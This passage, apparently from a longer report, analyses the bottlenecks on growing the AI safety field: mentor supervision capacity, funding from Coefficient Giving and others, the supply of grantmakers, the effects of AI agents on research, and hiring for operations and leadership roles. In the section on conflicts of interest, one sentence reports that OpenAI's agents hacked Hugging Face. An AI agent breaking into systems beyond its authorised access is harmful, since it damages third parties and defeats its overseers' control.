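| 4 | 190 | 174 | 190 |
| 5 | 209 | 200 | 209 |
| 6 | 230 | 229 | 230 |
| 7 | 253 | 253 | 253 |

With two trainees per mentor, some posts stay empty until year 7, so supervision limits growth until then and funding more posts would add nobody. With four trainees per mentor, the posts are full by year 4. The field then grows by only 10 per cent a year, and by year 7 it is no larger than it would have been with two trainees per mentor, though the extra training has added about 28 person-years of research. Between years 4 and 7, about 300 people finish training and compete for about 140 openings, so funding more posts would add researchers immediately.

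Senior hiring helps show which situation a real field is in. Some hiring managers report that funded senior posts stay empty, which suggests a lack of trained people. If experienced safety researchers couldn't find work, funding or headcount would be the more likely limit.

### Ryan Kidd's growth rates

In *AI safety undervalues founders* (November 2025), Ryan Kidd of MATS wrote that applications to be a mentor were growing 1.5-fold a year and applications to be a fellow even faster, while the number of working researchers was growing only 1.25-fold a year. He also discussed what it would take to make the field 10 to 100 times larger in eight years.

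At the current rate of 25 per cent a year, the field grows sixfold in eight years and takes a little over ten years to grow tenfold. Growing tenfold in eight years requires 33 per cent a year, and growing a hundredfold requires 78 per cent. In the model, even the small rise from 25 to 33 per cent increases the number of new trainees needed per mentor each year from about four to six. Growth of 78 per cent requires 31, more than any mentor could supervise properly.

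Kidd doesn't explain how he measured the 1.25-fold growth. It is close to the 26 per cent annual growth between McAleese's two headcounts, but Kidd had shared data with McAleese, so the figures may not be independent.

If both of Kidd's rates continued, the number of would-be mentors per working researcher would double in less than four years. Part of the gap between the rates could be a delay, since people who start training under a new mentor today take time to become independent researchers. But MATS turns most would-be mentors away, so much of the growth in mentor applications didn't add any supervision. Kidd thought the limit was a shortage of training programmes and founders.

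He also wrote that frontier AI companies had grown two- to threefold a year. In the model, a field that doubles every year needs 56 new trainees per mentor, so a company growing that fast must hire most of its senior staff already trained. AI safety organisations can do the same only if enough people elsewhere have the right skills. Hiring a senior researcher from another safety organisation doesn't make the field any larger.

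### Evidence from other sciences

In the model, *k* and *p* are independent, so a mentor who takes twice as many trainees produces twice as many seniors. Xing, Fan and colleagues (2022) give good reason to doubt this in *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups*. They combined an online family tree of academic mentors with publication records to follow 309,654 scientists in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. A trainee's group size was the number of people their mentor trained within five years before or after the trainee's graduation. A trainee "survived" if they trained at least one person in the 25 years after graduating, so survival is a fairly direct measure of how a field reproduces its mentors.

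Trainees from the largest quarter of groups survived less often than those from the smallest quarter, by 30 to 40 per cent in the 1990s. If doubling *k* cut *p* by that much, growth in the model would rise from 15 per cent to between 17 and 20 per cent, not to 25. But survivors from big groups trained more people and had more citations a year than survivors from small groups. In chemistry this more than made up for the dropouts, so trainees from big groups still trained more people on average.

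The loss might be smaller in AI safety. Xing and colleagues count a physicist who becomes a researcher at a company as a dropout, while a fellow who joins Anthropic's alignment team stays in the field and may supervise others there. The biggest groups may also be much more than twice the size of the smallest, so comparing them would overstate the loss from doubling a group's size. Xing and colleagues used matching to make the groups more comparable, but this can't rule out every difference between the people who join them.

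Mentors also differ from one another. *The role of mentorship on protégé performance* (2010), which used records of thousands of mathematicians over several centuries, found that those who trained more students also did better on other measures of academic success. This may be because strong researchers attract more students or because they can supervise more. If they can supervise more, a programme loses less by giving extra trainees to its best mentors than by asking every mentor to take one more.

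The best-known case of rapid expansion is the doubling of the budget of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. The budget rose from $13.6 billion in 1998 to $27.1 billion in 2003, or about 15 per cent a year (Hur, Ghaffarzadegan and Hawley, 2015, *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development*). The number of researchers it was meant to pay for could not grow that fast. Admissions to biomedical PhD programmes rose by 23 per cent in five years, and those students would need years to finish.

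Experienced people from elsewhere filled the gap. *Are Graduate Students Rational?* explains that because PhD training takes so long, most of the rapid increase in postdocs (researchers in temporary jobs after a doctorate) came from people with foreign PhDs. It adds that permanent faculty posts did not increase along with them. *Careers of an elite cohort of U.S. basic life science postdoctoral fellows* reports that the number of faculty with PhDs at medical schools rose by 48 per cent between 1993 and 2004. The two accounts may differ because some medical school faculty don't have permanent posts. Even a 48 per cent rise over that period is less than 4 per cent a year, far slower than funding grew.

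The extra money seems to have made postdocs wait longer for a permanent job. Hur and colleagues compared biomedical postdocs in national surveys from 1995, 2001 and 2003, and found that they spent longer as postdocs after the increase, with no significant change in their publications or conference papers. US citizens stayed longer but didn't publish more. Immigrants with permanent residence did publish more, though they didn't stay longer. This is mild evidence against the fear that a fast-growing field takes in much less productive people. But the surveys covered publications from the previous five years, including some from before the increase, and a count of papers doesn't measure their quality.

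The more serious trouble came when the budget stopped growing. About 60,000 people applied for the main NIH research grants in the five years to 2003, and nearly 90,000 did in the five years to 2015. *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding* reports that the number who received one stayed at about 27,500, while the budget lost 22 per cent of its purchasing power. The share of applicants who received a grant therefore fell from about 46 to 31 per cent. Funded posts had become the limit in biomedicine, but the field kept training people without accounting for that limit.

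Bourne (2013), in *A fair deal for PhD students and postdocs*, blames the way biomedical laboratories work, with trainees doing most of the research and relatively few principal investigators leading ever larger groups. A laboratory head who needs more work done therefore takes on more trainees, even if there will be no senior posts for them. *The writing on the wall* traces the habit further back, to average budget growth of about 9 per cent a year from 1970 to 1998, which led institutions to expect money to keep coming. Sampat (2023), in *Doubling Down*, calls the effects of the doubling mixed and recommends that any future increase include money for experiments and evaluation.

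AI safety could repeat this if funders paid for many more fellowships and then cut back, because the people already in training would finish after the money had gone. Industry jobs reduced the harm in biomedicine, where more of the elite postdocs who started in 1992–94 ended up in industry than in tenured academic research posts. AI companies could hire surplus safety researchers just as easily, but not necessarily to work on safety.

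### Which terms AI tools change

AI agents can now do much of the work that junior researchers used to do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often agents at the company finished research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes, the rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of requests to watch training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent of requests for code to run and serve models. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they hand over, so some of the improvement may come from better choice of tasks.

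These figures cover AI research in general. Nobody seems to have published a similar measurement for safety teams alone, but many of them run the same kinds of experiment with the same tools.

Agents could let each mentor take more trainees. An earlier OpenAI report with the same title, from September 2026, describes several teams that held office hours to help colleagues fix failing experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding office hours. If a mentor spends half of each meeting on such problems and agents take over all of that work, *k* could double, and the model's growth rate would rise from 15 to 25 per cent.

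But agents need supervision too. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports an average of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per OpenAI researcher per day. In the September report, OpenAI found that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. A senior researcher with a free hour can spend it on a trainee or on several agents, and the agents produce results sooner. In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. This result fits with what MATS's interviewees expect, that employers will want fewer juniors, though the question was hypothetical and didn't specify which colleagues would go.

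Faster experiments might shorten training, since a trainee would see the results of more decisions in a year. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. People using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which made them 1.8 times faster. The pilot covered a single, well-defined task and compared two AI models, so it doesn't measure the full benefit of using AI over working without it. Even if all three years of training went 1.8 times faster, modelled growth would rise only from 15 to 18 per cent.

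Training would probably speed up by less than that, because agents are weakest at the skills trainees take longest to learn. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents wrote, according to the September report. Researchers interviewed for the November report still criticised the agents' research judgement, though they credited OpenAI's coding agent with helping to generate key insights for the company's latest model. *p* could also fall if agents take over the junior work from which people learn this judgement.

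The model counts people, so it misses the increase in each researcher's output, which may be the largest effect of AI tools. Doubling every researcher's output would be equivalent to about five years of growth at 15 per cent. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence on how much AI speeds up research at a frontier company. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and thought that AI assistance explained most of the acceleration. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR had about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and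 there was no control group.

Progress on benchmarks is also different from output per researcher, and alignment research often has no clear measure of success to optimise. The people making AI more capable use the same agents, so safety researchers could double their output and still fall behind.

Agents also raise the cost of each researcher, so funding could become the limit sooner. In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. That is more than the top base salary of $500,000 in OpenAI's advertisement for a senior safety researcher. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, but a non-profit usually has to pay list prices or ask for a discount. The $16,000 a month that MATS allows each technical fellow for computing would last less than seven days at that rate.

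## Grant records and the supply of grantmakers

Excluding AI companies' own budgets, funders expect to commit about $1.8 billion to AI safety in 2026, up from roughly $500 million in 2025. That would pay for several times as many researchers as McAleese counted. Staff at the largest funder say they have too few people to evaluate grants for the money available, although organisations it won't support may still be short of money.

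### Where the money comes from

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

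The other figures in this table come from a public digest of funders compiled in mid-2026, and many of them are best guesses.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $20–40 million |
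| Six smaller funders | $29 million | At least $50 million |
| Total | About $500 million | About $1.8 billion |

The 2026 total could easily be wrong by a few hundred million dollars. Longview mainly advises large donors, and its figure depends on them giving as much in the second half of the year as in the first. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, spends part of its AI budget on biosecurity and on AI's effects on young people. Some money also appears twice because one funder gives it to another to distribute.

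Many commitments also cover several years, so grantees' annual spending will grow more slowly than the commitments. For example, Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research.

Governments pay for some outside research too. The UK AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million from public bodies, companies and charities. That is roughly 2 per cent of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. AI companies' gifts to outside researchers have also been fairly small, and some are in kind. For example, Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 per project in credits for the company's own service. These credits can't be used to pay salaries.

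The field has lost a major funder before. The FTX Future Fund, funded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, had given about $132 million to various causes when his exchange collapsed in November 2022. Coefficient Giving committed more than twice that amount to AI safety in August 2026.

Much more money may come from AI companies' founders and staff. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth about $112 billion when the company went public in November 2026. Anthropic also matches employees' gifts of shares, but many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

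Nobody knows how much of this money will go to AI safety. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5 per cent of the company's shares to a new fund, subject to shareholders' approval. The shares would be worth about $75 billion at the listing price, but Anthropic has not reserved any of the fund for safety research, and the fund's example of a possible use is helping workers harmed by AI. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, September 2026) reports a forecast by Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, that AI wealth would add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public. If 2.5 per cent of that went to AI safety, it would match Coefficient Giving's expected total for 2026.

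### What one more researcher costs

MATS's published monthly rates give a rough price for training one person. They are now $6,400 for the stipend and up to $16,000 for computing, compared with $5,000 and $8,000 for the previous cohort. The maximum monthly cost of these two items rose by 72 per cent.

The table shows the cost of a twelve-week fellowship at the new rates. Its staff figure is McAleese's estimate of 20 staff divided by the 175 fellows in the winter 2024–25 and summer 2025 cohorts.

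| Item | Cost per fellow |
|---|---|
| Stipend | $18,000 |
| Computing, if the fellow uses the whole budget | $44,000 |
| Housing, meals and travel, at an assumed $4,000 a month | $11,000 |
| Programme staff, at an assumed $150,000 each per year | $17,000 |
| Total | $90,000 |

Three quarters of fellows get an extension, and another six months at the same rates would cost $134,000 for each of them. That brings the average across all fellows to about $190,000. If 80 per cent of fellows stay in the field, MATS pays about $240,000 for each one who stays. If half of those would have joined the field anyway, each additional researcher costs about $475,000.

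These sums leave out the mentor's time, but two hours a week for twelve weeks would add only $6,000 even at a salary of $500,000 a year. If good mentors are scarce, their pay for those hours is unlikely to be the reason.

Anthropic spends about $15,000 a month on computing for each of its fellows, or $60,000 over the four-month programme. Over 35 per cent of past fellows joined the company, so it spends about $170,000 on computing, plus stipends, for each fellow it hires. The company may consider that a reasonable price for finding a good researcher, even without counting the research the fellows produce.

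Employing a researcher costs more than training one. An assumed $300,000 for salary and overheads, plus computing costs at MATS's rate, comes to about $500,000 a year. At that price, $1.8 billion would pay for 3,600 researchers for a year, six times McAleese's technical total of 604. Much of the money will go to policy work, field-building and later years of multi-year grants, but the gap is too wide for these to explain all of it.

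Fellowships are also cheap compared with what funders now give. A programme with 360 fellows a year would cost about $68 million at $190,000 each, or 4 per cent of the 2026 total. Funders could double or triple MATS if they thought the extra fellows would get good mentors and later find jobs.

### The claim that judgement is scarce

Grantmakers need time to decide where such sums should go. In March 2026, a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time workers worldwide were investigating and recommending AI safety grants. Including programme leaders, advisers and people in similar jobs raised the estimate to between 70 and 90. The grantmaker spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it, but the digest of funders points to a similar scale, with about 110 staff working on AI safety at the funders it covers.

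If 30 to 60 people distribute $1.8 billion a year, each handles an average of $30 million to $60 million. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving wrote in May 2026 that a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. The lower figure is close to the average for existing grantmakers. But the value of hiring someone depends on how much less the foundation would give without them, which could be far below the average if colleagues would have made the largest grants anyway.

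Muehlhauser thinks the money would usually sit idle. The former grantmaker regularly saw seemingly fundable proposals fail or wait too long because nobody had time to examine them properly. Coefficient Giving also closed an open call for AI governance proposals, partly to give its staff more time to create new projects. Closing a call while money is available is better evidence of a staff shortage than a job advertisement, because the funder gives up grants it might have wanted to make.

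Creating a project takes much longer than reviewing an application. A grantmaker has to identify work that nobody is doing, decide what kind of organisation could do it, find a founder and help that person get started. Muehlhauser says dozens of such projects need founders. He concedes that founders are scarce too, but argues that grantmakers can find more of them if they have time to search.

Coefficient Giving's results since then suggest that a shortage of grantmakers limits total funding less than Muehlhauser's argument implies. In May he expected about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures in 2026, and by September Coefficient Giving was on track to commit over $1 billion. It shortened investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. It approved a $10 million grant for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman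 12 days after the first conversation. It also makes larger grants, including its largest ever for AI safety, $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

The foundation still says that staff time is the main limit on its impact. Staff time can be the limit even if the foundation meets its spending target, because large grants to familiar organisations take less work per dollar than many small grants to unfamiliar ones. The shortage may therefore affect which projects get money more than how much the field gets in total.

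A commenter on Muehlhauser's post doubted that there was a shortage of grantmakers. The commenter extrapolated McAleese's count to about 1,400 people and calculated that the field had one grantmaker for every 28 workers. At ten people per organisation, each grantmaker would handle fewer than three organisations, some of which don't need grants. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was too low, and that the count should include everyone who could work on AI safety if funded. The commenter objected that this group might include almost everyone.

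The reply is right that a count of existing workers misses projects that nobody has started. But a funder that can always imagine another project can always say it is short of grantmakers, so the claim of a shortage needs evidence that the new projects succeed. Another commenter argued that Coefficient Giving has plenty of money and few strong applicants, in which case the value of more grantmakers depends almost entirely on how well they can create projects. The commenter had seen no good evidence on that and suspected that creating projects was very hard. The former grantmaker says that many of the best examples are too sensitive to publish.

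The number of grants one person can make also depends heavily on the method. In 2025, Coefficient Giving made 226 public AI safety grants, averaging well over $1 million, and it now has about 70 staff working on AI safety. Manifund, an online funding platform with one staff member working on AI safety, made 234 grants averaging about $26,000. It can do this because outside "regrantors" decide how to spend part of the money. Their time isn't included in its staff count, and a mistake with a $26,000 grant matters much less than one with a $20 million grant.

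The Survival and Flourishing Fund recruits people for a month or two to evaluate applications. Lightcone Commons, which started in 2026, similarly lets donors rely on outside evaluators and share the cost of a grant with other donors. If these evaluators choose well, many more people can judge grants than the 30 to 60 who do it full-time. Muehlhauser thinks this method suits unsolicited applications but is less useful for developing a strategy or finding founders.

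### How much experience grantmakers need

The same former grantmaker had said that Coefficient Giving had little trouble attracting bright young applicants, but lacked people with perhaps six or more years of work experience who could manage others. Muehlhauser disagreed with some readers' conclusion that all grantmakers had to be senior, saying that generalist jobs often suit people straight from university. He named four people on his team whom he had hired early in their careers, and said they had all moved large sums and contributed to strategy within 18 months.

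Both agree that juniors need experienced managers, so a foundation can't grow simply by hiring graduates. MATS's interviewees describe the same shortage of senior people in research. Some teams have still grown quickly. Longview went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team tripled over about the same period. But Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments are on course to grow about sixfold between 2024 and 2026.

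80,000 Hours takes a stricter view and advises people who want to make grants to become experts in a field first. Some policy advocates complain that too few grantmakers have worked in politics. One estimated that the grantmaking teams had four academic-style thinkers for every advocate, and argued that this imbalance leads them to fund research over campaigns. A governance grantmaker replied that advocates rarely learn which of their actions worked, so their experience teaches them less than one might expect. That grantmaker started young and may therefore underrate experience.

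Coefficient Giving's 2026 hiring round made applicants especially sceptical. In May, Muehlhauser said the foundation had extended the deadline because it had not received enough applications. According to a rejection email that one applicant posted, the foundation eventually received more than 1,500 applications and could advance only a fraction of them. Muehlhauser explained that the foundation often hires fewer people in a round than it planned because it won't lower its standard, partly to protect managers' time.

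Several readers thought that the standard for grantmakers must be too high if each missing grantmaker leaves millions of dollars unused. Their argument is strongest for simple work, such as renewing grants to organisations with a good record, where a less experienced person could save a senior colleague many hours. It is weaker for work that needs strategic judgement, because a poor choice of founder can waste several people's time as well as the grant. As a compromise, one reader suggested letting beginners make very small grants and gradually giving the best of them larger budgets.

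### Reliance on one funder and one industry

On the figures above, Coefficient Giving's share of the money falls from about 70 per cent in 2025 to 56 per cent in 2026, which is still enough for one foundation's preferences to shape the field. Its grantmakers sometimes can't support projects they consider good, because the donors object or the foundation worries about its reputation. A group that campaigns in a way the donors dislike may then have trouble finding money even though the field as a whole has plenty.

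Coefficient Giving agrees that this is a problem. It argued in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that new donors could help build a stronger coalition and support work that Good Ventures was less able to fund. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that it more than doubled the money it directed from other donors that year, to over $200 million for all causes. But if those donors follow the same grantmakers' advice, having more of them does little to help a project that Coefficient Giving rejects.

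The earlier question about five organisations that could each use another $10 million shows how several limits can operate together. Muehlhauser did not discuss the organisations individually, but gave four reasons why a good grantee might still lack money. The grantee might want more of its funding to come from other funders, whose money is scarcer. The extra spending might do some good but fall below Coefficient Giving's standard. Coefficient Giving might have funded the grantee recently and not have time to look again, or it might have the grantee waiting in a queue. Only the last two reasons reflect a shortage of grantmakers. The first reflects a shortage of money for anyone who needs independence from Coefficient Giving.

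Good Ventures is not running out of money. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced that Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving would give another $3.5 billion to global health charities. Both expect other donors to give more too, and want to prepare organisations to use the money. AI safety competes with global health for funding, but donors who can commit $3.5 billion to global health could probably afford more AI safety projects they considered excellent.

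New donors may not protect the field from a fall in the value of AI companies. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly in OpenAI, and much of the expected new money belongs to Anthropic's founders and staff. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose around 80 per cent of their value within two years. A commenter on a draft got an estimate of 10 per cent from Claude but would have guessed higher. Such a fall could reduce many donors' giving at once, while organisations still had to pay the staff they had hired when more funding was available.

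The money also creates a conflict of interest. Redwood helped investigate a breach in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stan points out that future funding for such independent scrutiny increasingly depends on the value of the companies that need scrutinising. A non-profit might hesitate to criticise Anthropic if Anthropic employees provided most of its funding, even if none of them asked it to hold back.

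### Company pay

AI companies compete with non-profits for the same researchers. OpenAI has advertised a base salary of up to $500,000, excluding shares, for a senior safety post, and Anthropic's stock market listing has made many of its employees millionaires. Coefficient Giving now encourages its strongest grantees to plan for higher salaries as well as larger computing budgets.

Funders could close much of the gap in base pay. Even an extra $250,000 a year for each of the 604 people in McAleese's technical count would cost $151 million, about 15 per cent of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. But much of that money would go to people who would have stayed anyway. Higher pay would enlarge the field only if it attracted people from outside or kept those who would otherwise leave.

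Company wealth could also help non-profits, because an Anthropic employee with several million dollars in shares can afford to take a lower salary or start an organisation. Coefficient Giving hopes to attract such people with Project Tailwind, which seeks and funds founders of ambitious safety projects. Many of Anthropic's staff will be freer to leave once they can sell their shares in spring 2027.

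### How grant records could show that money is the limit

Funders could settle much of this dispute by publishing, for each application, its score, the amount requested, the decision date, the amount granted and the amount spent a year later. If money were the limit, funders would run out of cash while rejecting projects their own staff had rated highly, and they would get an unexpected donation to such projects within months without adding grantmakers. If too few people could judge applications, cash would build up while applications waited for review. If supervision were the limit, grantees would have the money but leave posts or fellowship places empty, as some programmes already do.

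The public record best fits a shortage of grantmaking judgement at Coefficient Giving, because it closed a call for proposals while it still had money to give. Participants at a February 2026 meeting of leaders in the field also broadly agreed that talent, not funding, was the binding limit, though the organisers had invited many people from the same circles. Money may well be the limit for organisations that Coefficient Giving won't support. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to give about as much in 2026 as in 2025, and most other alternatives to Coefficient Giving are smaller.

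Spring 2027 will provide a test. If Anthropic's employees give large sums directly to those organisations, and the organisations hire good researchers within a few months while the number of grantmakers stays about the same, then lack of money was holding them back.

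## Surveys and job openings for operations and leadership roles

More grant money helps the field grow only if organisations have people who can turn it into working projects. In April 2026 Kairos, a non-profit that supports student AI safety groups, and Constellation, which runs a shared workspace in Berkeley, argued that the field's biggest shortage was of *generalists*, meaning people who run programmes, manage staff, recruit, handle communications or start organisations. Kairos later wrote that the shortage was becoming "the binding constraint for further growth of the field". The two organisations were launching a training programme for generalists at the time, so the claim needs independent evidence.

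### What leaders say they need

Field-builders often cite Rethink Priorities' survey of the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of leaders in effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Respondents rated how valuable it would be to recruit people with various skills over the next five years, on a scale from 1 to 7. Leadership and strategy had the highest average, at 6.8, and philosophical training the lowest, at 3.0. Management, policy expertise and media skills also scored well, ahead of research and most technical skills.

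Only 25 people answered the survey, about 64 per cent of the 39 attendees reported in *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 post event summary* (2024). The organisers had chosen guests with a focus on the movement's public image and funding, and some worked in communications, which may have raised the score for media skills. Respondents had half an hour for the survey, and several said their answers might change if they thought for longer.

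A bigger problem is that the question covered the whole movement. On average, respondents wanted 27 per cent of its resources to go to AI and the rest to causes such as global health and farm animals. Someone who thought animal charities badly needed leaders could give leadership a 7 without any view on AI safety. Nobody seems to have published a later round, and Zurek's review of talent constraints still relied on this one in spring 2026.

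Surveys of AI safety employers also find that operations and leadership roles are hard to fill. In Barnes's survey for 80,000 Hours, chiefs of staff, who take on work for a chief executive such as running a hiring round or drafting public statements, were among the hardest people to find. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* refers to two surveys, one by 80,000 Hours and one by a grantmaker, in which organisations struggled most to fill senior management and operations posts. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) adds executives and research managers to these hard-to-fill roles, relying partly on the views of one leader in the field.

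These answers describe more than one shortage. Clay, who analysed where fellows go, concluded from the forum survey that the seven most valued skills were all in management or communications. A commenter with long experience of hiring objected that "leadership/strategy" and "government and policy expertise" fall under neither. The commenter thought the field already puts a lot of effort into training policy people but has no programme for leadership and strategy, mostly because nobody knows how to teach them.

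The objection is sound, because a course in project management will not teach someone to decide what an organisation should work on. Another employer knew of tens or hundreds of people worth hiring as researchers, but had much more trouble finding anyone who could develop and carry out a strategy without help.

### What the job adverts ask for

Zurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI safety* (2026) uses adverts from the 80,000 Hours job board from March 2023 to March 2026. The board's staff give each job one or more skill tags, and Zurek counted the tags. Zurek separately looked at 349 leadership jobs, meaning those with a word like "director", "head" or "chief" in the title.

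| Skill tag | All adverts | Leadership adverts |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 43% | 9% |
| Policy | 24% | 34% |
| Software engineering | 21% | 3% |
| Operations | 15–19% | 36% |
| Information security | 19% | 6% |
| Management | 14% | 52% |
| Strategy | 12% | 27% |

The operations figure is a range because the job board used one tag for both operations and strategy jobs until mid-2024. The 12 per cent figure for strategy covers only adverts posted since then.

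The adverts show that organisations want many people who aren't researchers, especially as leaders, but not that these people are scarce. The percentages would be the same if every operations post had been filled within a week and every research post had stayed open for a year. The board's owners could test for scarcity by comparing how long each kind of advert stays up and asking employers whether they hired anyone.

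The leadership figures probably also understate how much research knowledge leaders need. The tags cover only the most important skills for each job, so an advert for the director of a research institute might be tagged "management" and "strategy" even if the employer would reject anyone who couldn't follow the research. Organisations fill many senior posts privately, so those posts never appear on the board.

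Some operations adverts aren't for operations jobs. *Are there enough opportunities for AI safety specialists?* describes a hand count of 40 adverts that the board listed under operations in AI safety. Nine were general applications with no particular vacancy and eight were for information security, which leaves 23 for operations jobs. If the same proportion were for operations jobs throughout Zurek's data, the board carried roughly 320 to 400 real operations adverts in three years, or one for every four or five research adverts. Research adverts presumably include some general applications too, so the true ratio is between that and the one for every two or three in the raw data.

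Demand has also risen unevenly. According to 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025), the number of AI jobs on its board grew throughout 2023, levelled off in 2024 and reached a record in January 2025.

### Training that favours researchers

In August 2025 Clay counted more than 20 full-time AI safety fellowships and knew of only three for people who didn't want to do research. None of the three accepted more than 2 per cent of applicants.

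Clay argued that this imbalance shrinks the supply of other staff in three ways. Research fellowships turn away people who would be better at something else. Someone at the 94th percentile as a researcher might just miss a place, but be at the 99th percentile in government work or advocacy. Newcomers also see thousands of people applying for research fellowships and conclude that research is the only way in. Finally, employers trust candidates who have done a well-known fellowship, so former researchers have an advantage even when they apply for other kinds of work.

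The percentiles are invented, but the point holds as long as skill at research and skill at advocacy don't always go together. The commenter who objected to Clay's reading of the survey also doubted that employers care so much about a fellowship as proof of commitment, but admitted that a familiar programme makes a CV easier to judge.

An acceptance rate of 2 per cent means at least 50 people applied for each place. The field is therefore not short of people who *want* to do this work, although some of them will have applied to all three programmes.

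By spring 2026, Kairos and Constellation had projected that about 2,000 research fellows and 300 others would train that year, according to 80,000 Hours' *Building the field of AI safety*. The 300 were spread over seven programmes in journalism, communications, policy, entrepreneurship and running student groups. Seven is more than Clay's three partly because it includes start-up incubators and a part of the field that Clay may not have counted. None of the seven mainly trains people to run an organisation's operations, and Kairos and Constellation thought that existing routes led to only five to ten field-building hires a year.

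There are seven research fellows for every other fellow. Kairos and Constellation put the existing workforce at a few thousand researchers and a few hundred generalists, or roughly ten to one, so on those figures training is no more tilted towards research than the field itself. The job adverts are better evidence of a mismatch. Even on the strictest reading, they include one operations job for every five research jobs, and hardly any of the 300 fellows are training for operations work.

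The field doesn't have to train all its own operations staff, because people can learn skills such as accounting elsewhere. Alignment research is much harder to learn outside the field.

### Hundreds of applicants and an empty post

Kairos and Constellation reported that a research opening often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while other openings may attract hundreds of applications but only zero to five from people who meet the basic requirements. They based this on their own experience and on anecdotes from organisations they know, which they didn't name in order to keep the results of recent hiring rounds private.

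The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, received thousands of applications for one round of its three-month policy fellowship, but only a few qualified people applied for the job of helping to run it, according to 80,000 Hours. The comparison is slightly unfair, since a fellowship is open to beginners and the job presumably wasn't. But it shows that a well-known organisation can struggle to hire even when its fellowship is very popular.

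A leadership role can attract hundreds of applicants and still be hard to fill. Suppose 400 people apply to run a programme, a quarter of them have enough management experience and a tenth know AI safety well. If the two were unrelated, ten people would have both. In practice, people with one are less likely to have the other, because experienced managers have mostly worked in other fields and people who know AI safety well are mostly young. The number with both could easily be three, and other organisations may be making offers to the same people.

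Some jobs don't require knowledge of the field. People in AI safety distinguish between "hard ops", such as finance, legal work and payroll, and "soft ops", such as running a fellowship or recruiting researchers. For hard ops, an organisation can hire an experienced accountant who has never heard of alignment, or pay an outside firm. Finance and legal tags each appear on only 1.2 per cent of Zurek's adverts, and Zurek concludes that the field probably doesn't need to attract more people with those skills.

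A programme manager at a small organisation makes strategic decisions every week, such as which mentors to invite, which of two good applicants is more likely to stay in the field, or whether to accept money from an AI company. 80,000 Hours says employers want people who already know the field because its priorities differ from those of an ordinary charity or start-up, staff work better when they share the mission, and busy teams have little time to teach newcomers. A recruiter who doesn't understand why a group studies deceptive models will find it hard to choose people for that work.

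The main dispute is over how long it takes to acquire this knowledge. An operations manager at a think tank that covers dozens of subjects argued that a good manager can learn enough about a new field in two or three weeks, while management itself is much harder to teach. One of the people who made the Kairos and Constellation argument replied that learning the field can take months and often doesn't happen, which makes hiring outsiders expensive and risky.

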